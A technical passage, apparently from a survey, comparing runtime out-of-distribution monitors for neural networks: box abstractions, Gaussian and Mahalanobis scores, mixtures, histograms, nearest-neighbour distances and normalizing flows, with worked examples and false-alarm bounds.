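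Counting also combines weak evidence from many neurons. Suppose an unfamiliar input gives each neuron a 20% chance of leaving its range instead of 5%. No single neuron is a reliable sign, since four in five still look normal. But the input gets only 67 votes on average and has a 0.8% chance of reaching 76, so the monitor catches more than 99% of such inputs.

Real neurons are not independent, which weakens the effect. If every pair of votes had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the count for normal inputs would rise from 2.0 to 6.1, and many more normal inputs would fall below 76. A designer therefore has to set the threshold from data. Hashemi and colleagues suggest tuning it on a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy images or an unrelated dataset, but in their experiments they set it at a quantile of the votes that familiar inputs received. When they monitored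 several layers, each had its own threshold, and any layer could raise the alarm.

A vote does not record how far a value is from the mean. A neuron 2.1 standard deviations away counts the same as one 20 away. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, keep this information. Like the box builders, they use only correctly classified training images, and they fit one mean and one standard deviation per neuron and class. For a new input they add up the deviations from the predicted class,

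s = Σᵢ |vᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ

and divide the network's top score, before softmax, by s. An input gets a low result if the network is unsure of the class or if its activations are unusual for that class. With squares in place of the absolute values, s would be the Mahalanobis distance squared for neurons that vary independently, and would rank vectors within a class exactly as the fitted density does.

Rabinowitz and colleagues compare a correctly classified hammerhead with another shark that the network mistook for one, and the other shark's deviations were much larger. Their theoretical reason for expecting bell curves is indirect. They conjecture from theorems about the *weights* of very wide two-layer networks that the activations for a class are also roughly Gaussian. They consider a proof for every modern network impractical and rely on testing instead.

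### Neurons that vary together

Treating the neurons separately misses unusual combinations of values that are each common on their own. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Each value in the vector (1.5, −1.5) is typical for its neuron, but familiar inputs hardly ever produce the two together. Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of example in their tutorial to motivate the Mahalanobis distance.

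That distance comes from fitting one joint Gaussian to the whole vector. For a layer of d neurons, its density is

p(v) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−M²/2), with M² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

Here μ is the mean vector, Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of every pair, and M is the Mahalanobis distance. Since p depends on v only through M, a threshold on p is also a threshold on M, and the accepted region is an ellipsoid. In the example with two neurons, the ellipse that holds 95% of normal vectors has its boundary at M² = 6.0. The monitor therefore rejects (1.5, −1.5), where M² is 45, and accepts (1.5, 1.5), where M² is 2.4.

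Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this monitor in 2018. It has a separate mean μ_c for each class but one covariance matrix for all of them. To fit it, a program

1. computes the mean vector of each class,
2. subtracts from every training vector the mean of its class,
3. computes a single covariance matrix from all the differences.

The anomaly score of a new vector is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Unlike the box monitor, this method does not check whether the network predicts that class.

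A shared covariance matrix can be estimated from fewer images per class. A layer of 512 neurons has 131,328 variances and covariances. With 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, estimates of a separate matrix for each class would be poor, and with fewer than 513 they would not be invertible. But Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that sharing a matrix only makes sense if all classes have a similar spread, which may not be true in deep networks. Hashemi and colleagues suggested another compromise for future work, fitting joint Gaussians to small groups of neurons and letting the groups vote.

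A further problem is that M² adds up deviations in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the classes. In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) to correct for this. They fit a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all training vectors regardless of class. The score is

min over c of (M_c² − M₀²)

where M_c is the distance to class c and M₀ is the distance under the second Gaussian.

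An example with two neurons shows what the subtraction does. Suppose two equally common classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each neuron has variance 1 within a class. Only the first neuron separates the classes, so its variance over all the data is 10, while the second neuron's is still 1.

| New vector | M_c² to the nearest class | M₀² | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), at a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
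| (3, 4), odd only on the second neuron | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The vector (3, 4) is the strangest of the three by plain distance. It is normal by relative distance because the deviation on the second neuron cancels out. The vector between the classes is then the strangest. Relative distance is better if strange values on the second neuron are harmless, but worse if they are the only sign that something is wrong.

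The relative score is also, up to constants, minus twice the logarithm of a ratio of two densities. It therefore follows the p/q rule above, with the pooled Gaussian as the guess for unfamiliar inputs. Under that guess, unfamiliar vectors tend to fall in the same general area as the training data rather than spread evenly over the whole space, so the score suits near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD ones.

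### Several bell curves at once

A class may contain distinct groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, and a single Gaussian then has its peak in the gap between them. A Gaussian mixture can avoid this. Its density is a weighted sum of K Gaussians,

p(v) = Σₖ πₖ · N(v; μₖ, Σₖ)

where the weights πₖ add up to 1. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximization, resembles k-means but lets a vector belong partly to several groups. It starts from K rough guesses and repeats two steps. First it computes how far each Gaussian is responsible for each training vector,

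rₖ(v) = πₖ · N(v; μₖ, Σₖ) / p(v)

The program then recomputes the weight, mean and covariance of every Gaussian, counting each vector in proportion to its responsibility. Each round raises the likelihood of the training data or leaves it unchanged, and the program stops when the gain becomes negligible.

With enough components, a mixture can approximate practically any density, which is why Hashemi and colleagues suggested it as a possible replacement for their single bell curves. But each component has its own covariance matrix, so recent systems first reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that control robots from camera images and instructions, uses principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to 64 dimensions. This method keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, and here they retained 95% of the variance.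 Each covariance matrix then has 2,080 distinct entries. However, an input that is unusual only in a discarded direction gets a normal score.

That system thresholds the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component rather than p(v). This distance leaves out the components' weights πₖ and volumes, so a component that accounts for one training vector in a thousand gets an accepted ellipsoid just like one that accounts for half of them. The method is similar to a union of boxes, but with an ellipsoid instead of a box for each cluster.

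*GEM* (2025) simplifies further. It monitors agents that operate phones, computers and browsers through their screens, and reduces each activation vector to a single number, its distance from the mean of the training vectors. It fits a one-dimensional mixture to these distances and accepts a new input if its distance lies within n standard deviations of any component's mean. To choose the number of components, it minimizes the Bayesian information criterion,

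BIC = q · ln m − 2 · ln L

where q is the number of fitted parameters, m the number of training vectors and L the likelihood. An extra component has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters.

Distance from the center doesn't measure direction, so this works only if unfamiliar inputs lie nearer to or farther from the center than familiar ones. Whether they did depended heavily on the network. On smartphone tasks, the monitor was right for 99.8% of inputs with vectors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 33.1% with vectors from OS-Atlas-Base-7B.

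### Histograms and coverage

A histogram requires no assumption about the shape of the density curve. It divides a neuron's range into bins and counts the training values in each. The density in a bin is the share of values that fall in it, divided by the bin's width. A histogram of whole vectors is infeasible, since ten bins for each of 84 neurons would make 10⁸⁴ cells, so designers keep one histogram per neuron or reduce the data to one dimension in another way.

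Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, borrow from software testing the idea that errors are likelier in states that the tests rarely reached. They first turn each neuron's output zᵢ into a state between 0 and 1,

ẑᵢ = sigmoid(α · zᵢ · gᵢ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how steeply. The factor gᵢ measures the neuron's influence on the prediction as the rate at which the gap between the network's softmax output and a uniform distribution changes with zᵢ. The same activation therefore gives a different state depending on how much the neuron influences the prediction.

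A program then builds a histogram κᵢ of each neuron's states over the training set. The coverage of a new state is

Φᵢ(ẑᵢ) = min(κᵢ(ẑᵢ), r) / r

and the monitor averages this over the neurons in a layer and adds up the layers. A low total leads to an alarm. If r is 0.5 and three neurons have states with densities of 2, 0.25 and 0, their coverages are 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The cap means that a state counts as fully normal once it is common enough, so a few very common states cannot outweigh the rest.

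The choice of r determines whether the method behaves more like a box abstraction or a density estimate. If r is tiny, every bin with at least one training value gets a coverage of 1 and every empty bin gets 0, so the monitor counts how many neurons are in a state that occurred in training. This is much like counting broken box limits, except that it also detects gaps inside the range. If r is larger than every density, the coverage is proportional to the density. Liu and colleagues warn that noisy values gain too much influence when r is too low, and that when r is too high, a training set with many similar images makes other legitimate states look rare.

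*HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) uses histograms differently, making one per *input*. For a layer with weights Wᵢⱼ and incoming values xⱼ, it computes all the products |Wᵢⱼxⱼ| and records the share that falls into each bin. It leaves out products below a small limit ε, because ReLU produces so many zeros that they would dominate the first bin. It also computes an average histogram for each class, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new input's histogram is too far from the average for the predicted class. If the monitor covers several layers, it accepts an input only when the histogram at every layer is close enough to that layer's average.

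They use the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one histogram into the other, where effort is the share moved times how far it moves. Changing (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0.5, 0, 0.5) means moving half of the total by one bin, so the distance is 0.5. Changing it into (0, 0.5, 0.5) means moving one half by two bins or both halves by one bin each, so the distance is 1.

These histograms do not record which connection produced which product, so two inputs that activate different neurons can produce the same histograms. This did not seem to matter on ImageNet, where Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report an average FPR95 of 0.03% for a ResNet-50, compared with 20.7% for the next best method. But when they trained a small network on eight CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other two, using only the last layer, the FPR95 was 82%. They also tuned ε for accuracy at detecting OOD inputs,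 so their monitor is not built from familiar data alone.

*COMBOOD* (2026) uses two kinds of features: the penultimate layer's activation vector, scaled to length 1, and the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. For familiar inputs, the distribution of these extremes has a single peak but can be lopsided. The method applies a Yeo–Johnson transform to the extremes instead of building a histogram of them. This transform stretches the scale to make the distribution more symmetric, and the method then standardizes the result to mean 0 and variance 1.

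### Distance to the nearest training vectors

Designers can also skip the fitting and keep the training vectors themselves. In the version Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, the monitor scales each vector to length 1 and measures the distance rₖ from a new vector to its k-th nearest neighbor among the training vectors. It raises an alarm if rₖ is too large.

This is a density estimate in disguise. A ball of radius rₖ around the new vector contains k of the m training vectors, or a share k/m. Dividing by the volume of the ball gives

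p(v) ≈ k / (m · V_d · rₖ^d)

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. With 1,000 vectors in two dimensions, k = 10 and a radius of 0.1, the estimate is 0.32. Since k, m and V_d are the same for every input, a longer distance always means a lower density. Ranking inputs by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by estimated density, and the threshold can be set directly on rₖ.

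The number k determines how much a single odd training vector matters. Suppose the neuron with the stray 9 produces a new value of 8.9. With k = 1, the distance is 0.1 and the monitor probably accepts the value. With k = 10, the other nine neighbors come from the main group, so the distance is about 5.9. *Act, Think or Abstain* uses k = 1 for the nearest-neighbor alternative to its mixture, so that averaging over neighbors doesn't hide isolated and uncommon states. This makes the score more local, but it also creates a small accepted region around each stray training vector.

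### Flows

A normalizing flow is the most flexible method here that still gives an explicit density. It learns an invertible function that transforms the distribution of activation vectors into a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to compute. The density of an activation vector then follows from the change-of-variables formula.

With one neuron, suppose f doubles all distances near v. The values in a small interval around v end up in an interval twice as long around f(v). The probability is the same in both, so the density at v is twice the density at f(v). In several dimensions, the factor by which f stretches volume near v is the absolute value of the determinant of its Jacobian J, the matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input. Hence

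log p(v) = −½‖f(v)‖² − (d/2) · log 2π + log |det J(v)|

The first two terms are the log density of a standard Gaussian at f(v), and the third corrects for how f stretches the space. If f only shifts and linearly rescales the vector, the formula reduces to the joint Gaussian with its Mahalanobis distance. A flow also allows functions that bend the space.

As *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) explains, the function must be invertible and its determinant cheap to compute. For a general function of 512 numbers, the determinant takes on the order of 512³, or 134 million, operations per input. The coupling layer, the building block of a flow called RealNVP, avoids this by splitting the vector into two halves a and b:

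a′ = a
b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

Here s and t are small neural networks. Because a is still available, subtracting t(a) from b′ and dividing the result by exp(s(a)) undoes the step. The log determinant is the sum of the entries of s(a). The next layer swaps the roles of the halves, so after a few layers every entry has changed in a way that depends on the others.

For example, let a = 1 and b = 3, and suppose the networks give exp(s) = 0.5 and t = −1. Then b′ = 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If this is the only layer, the log density is −½(1² + 0.5²) − log 2π + log 0.5 = −3.16, so p(v) is about 0.043.

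Fitting a flow means adjusting s and t by gradient descent to maximize the total log density of the training vectors. The monitored network stays unchanged. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) scales vectors from a ResNet18 to length 1, fits a flow with four coupling layers to them, and uses the resulting likelihood as the score.

Other recent flows train on anomalies as well as normal data. *ResAD++* (2025) has two target Gaussians, centered at 0 for normal features and at 1 for abnormal ones. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attaches a flow to a frozen network that labels the parts of street scenes, and trains the system on street images with foreign objects pasted in. Its anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood. Such examples help if real anomalies resemble them, but the designer has to guess what those anomalies will look like.

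A flow's flexibility does not help with every task. In *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Gasimov (2026) built a runtime monitor for traffic-sign classifiers and tested it on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause errors. A flow fitted to the pixels detected them well, but detection became much worse when Gasimov added activations from the classifier's hidden layers to the flow's input. According to Gasimov, a successful attack makes these activations look like those of the wrong class, so the flow scores them as normal. This is weak evidence about flows fitted to activations alone, because the test used deliberate attacks and a flow fitted to pixels and activations together.

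### Why engineers choose densities

A single odd training image has limited influence on a fitted Gaussian. For the neuron with the stray 9, the fitted mean is 2.51 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the typical range is [1.80, 3.21]. Without the 9 it would be [1.92, 3.08]. The 9 widens this range by about a fifth, whereas it makes a single box seven times as wide. Rabinowitz and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer Gaussians, since one mislabeled image can distort methods that model only the most extreme values.

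This depends on the method, however. A mixture can fit a whole component to the stray vector. If that component can shrink freely, the likelihood grows without limit, so designers usually set a minimum variance. If a large share of the training data is mislabeled, even a single Gaussian shifts noticeably. Ruff and colleagues note that a designer can compensate by rejecting a larger share of the training distribution, though this causes more false alarms.

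A density also ranks all inputs from most to least typical, whereas the original box monitor can only accept or reject them. An operator can inspect the least typical inputs first, or change the false alarm rate by moving one threshold, without refitting anything. Ruff and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where missing an anomaly could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, while a system that handles a constant stream of data may need a looser one.

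Hashemi and colleagues also argue that bell curves describe neurons better than intervals do. They plotted histograms of the values of twelve randomly chosen neurons, three for each of four image datasets, and drew the fitted bell curve over each one. They judged the fit very accurate for four neurons and named five that behaved somewhat differently. Overall, they found the values closer to a bell curve than to an even spread. This is the relevant comparison because, by the smallest-volume argument, frequencies are useful only if the values are not spread evenly.

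The check covered only twelve neurons, judged by eye without a statistical test. ReLU may explain the mismatches, because a symmetric curve cannot match a distribution that has been cut off on one side. All five poorly fitting neurons had histograms that start at zero, as expected after ReLU, while three of the four good fits had values on both sides of zero. Hashemi and colleagues suspected that the mismatches came more from the estimated means and standard deviations than from the choice of a bell curve, and suggested computing those estimates differently or trying other models.

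## Which shape fits real activations

The per-neuron Gaussian monitor is similar to a box monitor because it also checks each value against a lower and an upper limit. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) note in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* that it technically uses a single hyperrectangle, or box. But its limits mark each neuron's typical range instead of the training extremes, and it tolerates a few values outside that range.

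This tolerance changes the shape of the accepted region. If a monitor checks two neurons and requires only one of them to be typical, the other can have any value, so the accepted region is a cross with infinitely long arms. Similarly, in the earlier example where a vector needed 76 votes out of 84, any eight neurons could take any value.

As Hashemi and colleagues note, the box monitor takes correlations between neurons into account, but only because it clusters the vectors before fitting boxes. Their 2024 monitor adopts the clustering step, fits bell curves to each cluster separately, and has the neurons vote using the ranges of the nearest clusters. This improved detection in their tests.

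### Three small cases

Three sets of 1,000 training vectors show where the methods disagree. The first comes from the two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 described earlier, and the new vector is (2, −2). In the second, 999 values of one neuron follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the remaining value is 8, and the new value is 5. In the third, half of one neuron's values are centered on 0 and half on 10, both with standard deviation 1, and the new value is 5. For simplicity, the second monitor in the table requires every neuron to be typical.

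| Monitor | Correlation: (2, −2) | Outlier: 5 | Two groups: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| A typical range for each neuron | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| One joint Gaussian | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| One box per cluster | rejects | depends on the clusters | rejects |
| Gaussian mixture | rejects | rejects | rejects |

In the correlation case, each neuron's training values run from about −3.2 to 3.2. The box therefore contains both (2, 2) and (2, −2), and both vectors lie just within the typical ranges. A joint Gaussian separates them, with Mahalanobis distances of 2.1 and 8.9. Two boxes can also separate them. K-means cuts the long, narrow cloud of vectors across the middle, which gives one box from roughly −0.4 to 3.2 on both neurons and another from −3.2 to 0.4, and (2, −2) lies outside both.

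As with the stray 9, the outlier stretches a single box far more than a fitted bell curve. The box's upper limit rises from about 3.2 to 8, while the curve's standard deviation rises only to 1.03, so the new value of 5 is still 4.8 standard deviations from the mean. In a layer with many neurons, however, the input would lose just one vote because of it. Clustering does not solve the problem immediately either. K-means first divides the 999 ordinary values into about four clusters, because each of these splits reduces the sum of squares by more than isolating the 8 would. Until then, the 8 belongs to the top cluster, whose box therefore contains the 5.

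In the third case, a single Gaussian has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.1, so the empty midpoint is 1.6 times as probable as the center of either group. Under a mixture of two Gaussians, the midpoint is about 134,000 times less probable than the centers. Two boxes, from about −3 to 3 and from 7 to 13, exclude the gap.

The mixture gives the most sensible results in the table, but it is hard to fit to a large network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that attempts to use mixtures on already trained networks had not yet succeeded at ImageNet scale. In the 2024 tests by Hashemi and colleagues, splitting the data into clusters also made a joint Gaussian worse. A joint Gaussian already models correlation, and clustering leaves fewer vectors for estimating each covariance matrix.

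### The empty corners of a box

Even without correlation or separate groups, a box contains a lot of empty space. A disc fills 79% of the square around it. In d dimensions, for even d, a ball fills the share

π^(d/2) / (2^d · (d/2)!)

of its enclosing box, which is only 0.25% for d = 10. The rest of the volume is in the corners. There are 2^d of them, and each is √d times as far from the center as the middle of a face is.

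A fairer comparison between a box and a ball uses regions that accept similar shares of familiar inputs, because activation vectors do not fill a ball that fits inside the box. With 40 independent neurons whose values follow standard bell curves, and 1,000 training vectors, the box is about 6.5 wide on each neuron. A new value has a 2/1001 chance of falling outside its neuron's training range, so across all 40 neurons the box rejects about 8% of familiar vectors. A ball that rejects only 5% of them has a radius of 7.5 and extends past the faces of the box, yet its volume is about a millionth of the box's.

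The two shapes therefore flag different kinds of unusual activations. If all 40 neurons are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, the vector is well inside the box and gets all 40 votes from the per-neuron monitor, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 90, far above the 95% limit of 56. If one neuron is 4 standard deviations from its mean and the others are in their normal range, the box rejects the vector, but the joint Gaussian accepts it because its squared distance is only about 55. In a layer of 512 neurons, a single neuron typically has to be about 7 standard deviations from its mean before the joint Gaussian rejects the vector.

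Clustering helps less with these corners than with gaps between groups. Suppose k-means cuts the cloud of 40-dimensional vectors in half along one neuron. The two boxes together have about 8% of the original box's volume, but only because each encloses 500 vectors instead of 1,000, and a smaller sample has a narrower range on each neuron. If the limits on the other neurons stayed the same, the total volume would not change. The narrower limits also raise the false alarm rate from about 8% to 14%. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that very small clusters make a monitor overfit.

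The clustering algorithm also affects detection. Yahiaoui and colleagues prefer complete linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose most distant members are closest together. This discourages long, thin clusters, which would need large boxes. Increasing the number of clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened it for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. K-means did worse than complete linkage. With single linkage, which merges clusters by their *nearest* members and so tends to form long chains, changing the number of clusters had little effect.

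### Cutting the corners off

The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training vectors, would remove the empty corners, but it is much too small. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 entries from the 512-dimensional vectors of a ResNet18 and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

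| Images | 10 entries | 20 entries | 30 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

For vectors with 30 entries, a monitor that accepted only points in the hull would reject nearly every familiar photograph. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) likewise found test images a significant distance outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer just before classification. By contrast, a box around CIFAR's 50,000 training vectors for 30 neurons should reject at most about 0.12% of new vectors from the same source. A box therefore needs some of its empty space to accept familiar inputs that combine ordinary values in new ways.

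Octagons are a compromise between the box and the hull, but their extra limits create many more opportunities for false alarms. If m training vectors and a new one come from the same source, the new one breaks any given limit with probability at most 1/(m + 1). MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. With 40 neurons, a familiar image would therefore break an average of at most about 0.013 limits for a box, which has 80, and 0.53 for an octagon, which has 3,200. The share of images that cause an alarm can be lower than these averages, because one image can break many limits at once.

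Octagons did little better than boxes on MNIST, and Henzinger and colleagues described their results with tighter shapes as unconvincing. Wu and colleagues also considered zonotopes (shapes formed by adding line segments together) and general polyhedra, but kept boxes after a preliminary study, partly because boxes require little computation.

The corners matter only if unfamiliar inputs land in them. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that unfamiliar photographs drove some neurons in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to unusually high values. If such a value exceeds the neuron's training maximum, the vector falls outside the box, and the empty corners make no difference. So boxes probably work better in practice than the enormous volume of their corners suggests, although the evidence is only a small trial on digits and one pattern in a photograph classifier,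 and may not hold for other networks.

### The pile-up at zero

The many zeros that ReLU produces create a different problem for both schools. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) measured the share of zeros in ResNet-18 networks with some weights removed. It rose with depth, from about 30% in the first group of layers to about 65% in the last. With Swish, a smooth activation function, the share stayed below 1%.

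The pile-up at zero can be far larger in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) examined the hidden layer in each transformer block, where ReLU is applied. On average, only 3.0% of the values were above zero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image model. Before training, the share in T5-Base was about 50%.

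Sun and colleagues model such values as a rectified Gaussian, a bell curve with everything below zero moved to zero. An ordinary bell curve fits this shape badly. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has mean −1.55 and standard deviation 1, so it is positive for about 6% of familiar inputs. After ReLU, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the typical range is −0.25 to 0.30. The lower limit never triggers a vote against an input, since no value can be negative. The upper limit excludes about half of the familiar inputs that make the neuron fire. A box built from 1,000 inputs would run from 0 to about 1.7 and exclude hardly any of them.

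Boxes can reject many familiar inputs when clusters are small. If a neuron fires for 1% of familiar inputs, it has a 37% chance of staying silent for all 100 images in a cluster, which sets its limits to [0, 0]. In a layer with 300 such neurons, about 110 would have these limits. If the neurons fire independently, about two thirds of new familiar images would fall outside the limits of at least one of them. Li, You and colleagues found rarely active neurons in the first hidden layer of T5-Base, where about 93.5% of neurons fired for less than a tenth of the inputs but none was permanently silent. A neuron that never fires in the training data also prevents a joint Gaussian from being used directly, because the neuron's variance is zero and the covariance matrix therefore has no inverse.

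One remedy is to monitor the pre-activations. Hashemi and colleagues tried monitoring both pre-activations and activations in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. They used the best number of clusters for each and set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified familiar images passed.

| Inputs the network got wrong | Caught using pre-activations | Caught using values after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
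| Familiar images | 21.7% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 39% | 3% |
| Images with salt-and-pepper noise | 26.2% | 0.4% |

The gap probably arises because inputs with weak activations produce many zeros, and zero is within the typical range of most neurons. Before ReLU, the monitor can still distinguish a slightly negative value from a very negative one.

Another approach uses the sign of the pre-activations. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that watches only neurons whose pre-activations are always positive or always negative for a given class. It sets a limit for each of these neurons and counts how many limits a new input breaks. Yahiaoui and colleagues give a geometric reason to consider the sign. If a box on pre-activations includes both positive and negative values for n neurons, the set of inputs it accepts can consist of up to 2ⁿ pieces, with the network computing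 a different linear function on each. For fully connected networks, they therefore cluster training inputs by their on/off patterns before building the boxes, so that each box includes both signs for fewer neurons.

### Changing the coordinates

Boxes and Gaussians also depend on the coordinates in different ways. Let g be any strictly increasing function of one neuron's value, such as a logarithm for positive values. Then

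l ≤ v ≤ u exactly when g(l) ≤ g(v) ≤ g(u)

so rescaling the training values and the new value with g leaves the box's verdict unchanged, provided the clusters stay the same and nobody has enlarged the box. ReLU does not qualify, because it maps all negative values to the same number. If the training pre-activations run from −2 to 3, a box on them rejects a new value of −5. After ReLU, the box runs from 0 to 3 and accepts it as 0.

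A rotation can change whether a box accepts a vector, because each new coordinate combines the values of several neurons. In the correlation case, suppose the new coordinates are (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The vector (2, −2) becomes (0, 2.83). The training values of the second coordinate lie between about −1 and 1, so a single box in the new coordinates rejects the vector that the original box accepted.

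The Mahalanobis distance does not change under a rotation, or under any other invertible linear map. If A is an invertible matrix and every vector v becomes Av + b, the mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. The new squared distance is

(A(v − μ))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(v − μ) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

because the factors of A cancel. This matters because an engineer could rotate a layer's output and undo the rotation in the weights of the next layer. The network would give exactly the same answers, but a box monitor might not. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the individual neurons are meaningful units. ReLU is a reason to think that they are, since it acts on each neuron separately.

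Nonlinear rescaling changes the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the logarithm of a neuron's value follows a standard Gaussian. On the logarithmic scale, the values 20.1 and 0.05 are each 3 standard deviations from the mean. On the original scale, the first is 8.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second only 0.7. On either scale, a box around a thousand training values would typically contain both. A designer who fits a Gaussian therefore has to find coordinates in which the data look Gaussian.

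Müller and Hein tested how well the Gaussian assumption holds in image networks trained on ImageNet. If the 1,024 entries of a vector were independent standard Gaussians, its length would nearly always be close to 32, varying by only about 2%. Vectors drawn from the Gaussians fitted to one network, SwinV2-B, did vary little in length, but the real training vectors varied much more, both within and between classes. Short vectors tended to get small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was familiar, and many unfamiliar images had short vectors. For SwinV2-B, a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass also let through 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO test set, compared with 31.3% for ViT-augreg, a network whose vectors were close to Gaussian.

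Their remedy is to divide every vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. This change is nonlinear, so it can alter the distances. They also measured how far the variance of each class departs from the shared covariance matrix, as the average squared relative difference over all directions. Normalizing the vectors reduced this average from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. It stayed at 0.05 for ViT-augreg, where the fit was already good. This check is much more thorough than judging twelve histograms by eye, and it shows that how well a Gaussian fits depends heavily on the network.

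Heavy tails make boxes looser, even though boxes do not assume a bell curve. For a Laplace distribution, which is heavier-tailed, the extremes of a thousand values typically lie about 4.8 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.2 for a bell curve. For designers who use means and standard deviations, Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and guarantees that at least 1 − 1/k² of the values lie within k standard deviations of the mean. To be sure of covering 95% of the values, the range has to extend about 4.5 standard deviations each way, which is wider than a typical box around a thousand values from a bell curve.

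Yahiaoui and colleagues also normalize most of their features before building boxes. The limits then apply mainly to the values' relative sizes, so the monitor is less sensitive to inputs that differ from the training data only in how strongly the neurons respond.

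## What each approach can guarantee

To certify a system, an engineer needs to know how its monitor will behave on untested inputs. Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about box monitors. According to Proposition 1, the monitor accepts every input used to build it, because each box runs from the lowest to the highest value in its cluster. This guarantee requires no assumption about the data, but it gives no acceptance rate for new inputs.

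Proposition 2 concerns boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. A monitor with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction, because the vector of any input that belongs to the predicted class is already inside a box. Any input the monitor rejects therefore does not belong to the predicted class.

No finite sample can confirm that a box covers every value familiar inputs can produce. Suppose a neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lowest and highest of a thousand training values are 0.001 and 0.999. One familiar input in 500 will still fall outside this range. More data make the gap smaller but never close it, and if the values follow a bell curve, they have no limit to reach. The lower limit is an exception for ReLU neurons, whose outputs are never negative. If such a neuron outputs 0 for even one training input,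 its lower limit is 0 and no later value can fall below it.

### What a finite sample gives

A finite sample still supports a weaker guarantee. Take n earlier values of a neuron and one new value, all drawn independently from the same source. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1). The same is true of the lowest. The new value therefore falls outside the range of the earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1), or less if ties can occur. For a box over d neurons, the chance that at least one value is out of range is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

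average false alarm rate ≤ 2d / (n + 1)

The bound holds for any distribution and any dependence between the neurons. The true average is only slightly below the bound if the neurons are independent, but it drops to 2/(n + 1) if they all rise and fall exactly together.

The table applies the bound to the experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, with one box per class and layer.

| Monitored neurons | Training images per class | Bound on false alarms |
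|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 in the last hidden layer | 6,000 | 1.3% |
| MNIST, 283 in four layers | 6,000 | 9.4% |
| Traffic signs, 84 in one layer | 912 on average | 18.4% |

The last figure fits the decision to enlarge the traffic-sign boxes by 10%. If ReLU has already been applied and each neuron outputs zero for some training images, no activation can fall below the lower limits, and the bounds are about half as large.

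Clustering raises the bound. If a designer fixes k groups in advance and draws a box around each, at most 2dk of the n + 1 vectors can be the lowest or highest of their group on some neuron. The new vector is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the bound becomes 2dk/(n + 1). With three clusters per class, the bound is 4% for the 40 MNIST neurons and 55% for the traffic signs. With six, the traffic-sign bound exceeds 100% and is useless. This is another reason to use fewer clusters when data are scarce, as Henzinger and colleagues did for the traffic signs.

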